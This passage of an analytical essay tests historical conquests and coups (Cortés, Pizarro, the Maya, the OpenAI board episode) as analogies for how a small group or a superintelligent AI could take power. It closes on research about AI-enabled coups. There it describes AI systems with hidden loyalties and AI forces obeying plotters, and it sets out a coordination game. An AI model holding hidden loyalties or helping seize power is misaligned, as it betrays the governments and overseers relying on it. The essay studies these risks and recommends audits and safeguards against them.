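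Historians, including Matthew Restall in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, dispute the claim that small groups of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Native allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, so the conquest was in many ways a civil war, according to the summary of Restall's argument in Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking force. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) says Restall sometimes attacks views that few readers still hold, but this criticism doesn't affect the troop numbers.

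The objection weakens any comparison based on 500 men against millions. It does less to weaken the claim that attackers can win by exploiting a flaw, because Cortés found such a flaw in the resentment of Aztec rule. How the Spaniards came to rule their allies afterward, with so small a share of the troops, still needs explaining. Establishing that rule took much longer. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control of Peru to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

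Other readers argued that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had replaced Cortés's hostage. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo first limited the conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew this limit after reading three history books. The main reply is that disease didn't help Albuquerque. Kokotajlo also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the empires far stronger than the invaders.

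That last calculation assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. If an epidemic kills the officials who hold an army together, the army may lose much more than 90% of its ability to act because, in Singh's terms, the survivors no longer know whom the others will follow. It is therefore hard to estimate from these cases how much disruption an attacker needs, but an attacker who could cause an epidemic or a communications failure wouldn't have to wait for one to happen.

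Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. He answers that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. They had more failures than this suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. Given these failures, we can't work out an attacker's odds from three victories, though the failures don't show that the victories were pure luck.

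A commenter pointed out that the Spaniards had much more trouble with the Maya, who were divided into many small states, than with the Aztecs or Incas. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a ruler an invader could take hostage and a capital worth capturing, while the Maya had no single center. This agrees with Luttwak's view that coups work best in centralized states.

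A January 2026 essay, written with extensive help from AI, contains a larger collection of analogies, with precedents for 13 ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong. The precedents for takeover include the Norman and Manchu conquests, the Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd, the East India Company's rise from trading firm to ruler, and Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, five days after the board removed him.

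The essay shows that small groups have taken control in very different settings. But adding examples doesn't solve the problem of selection, because they were chosen for their outcomes, so a reader can't tell how many trading companies tried to become governments and failed. Several cases also ended badly for the winner. A coalition defeated Napoleon, and senators killed Julius Caesar. The OpenAI case looks most like one of Singh's coordination games. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and each signature made it safer for the next employee to sign.

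### Which human obstacles AI would remove

Almost everyone in these records started with some standing. Powell and Thyne define a coup as coming from within the state apparatus, so its plotters have standing by definition. The LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* uses a statistical model and finds that the military's existing influence in government is by far the strongest predictor of coup risk. Even Cortés could present himself as the representative of a powerful king. The records therefore provide little evidence about attackers with no office, troops or reputation. An AI system would have to acquire these things, work through people who have them, or already hold a position that people had given it.

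Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine the last two possibilities in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that would-be rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, officials may leak a plan, and workers may strike. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader who controls the systems needs far fewer people to cooperate. They worry most about systems built to be loyal to one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

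The two-commander game shows how much this could matter. If an AI-controlled force that is certain to obey the plotters takes B's place, and A knows this, then *q* is 1. Staying loyal gives A −5 and joining gives 1, so A joins despite preferring the government. The plotters gain A's troops without persuading anyone, and the equilibrium in which the coup fails no longer exists.

The same change can protect a government. If B is an AI force that is certain to refuse illegal orders, *q* is 0. A then gets 3 by staying loyal and −5 by joining, so the equilibrium in which the coup succeeds disappears. But this works only if A believes the force will refuse, and nobody can currently verify that reliably.

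A hidden loyalty would make that belief dangerous, because everyone would count on the AI force to defend the government until it attacked. A's troops might still resist at first, since A expected B to be loyal, but the defenders would have lost half their strength before they knew there was a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. Splitting military work among several AI systems would also keep some of the protection that a divided human army provides, as long as the systems don't all share the same hidden flaw.
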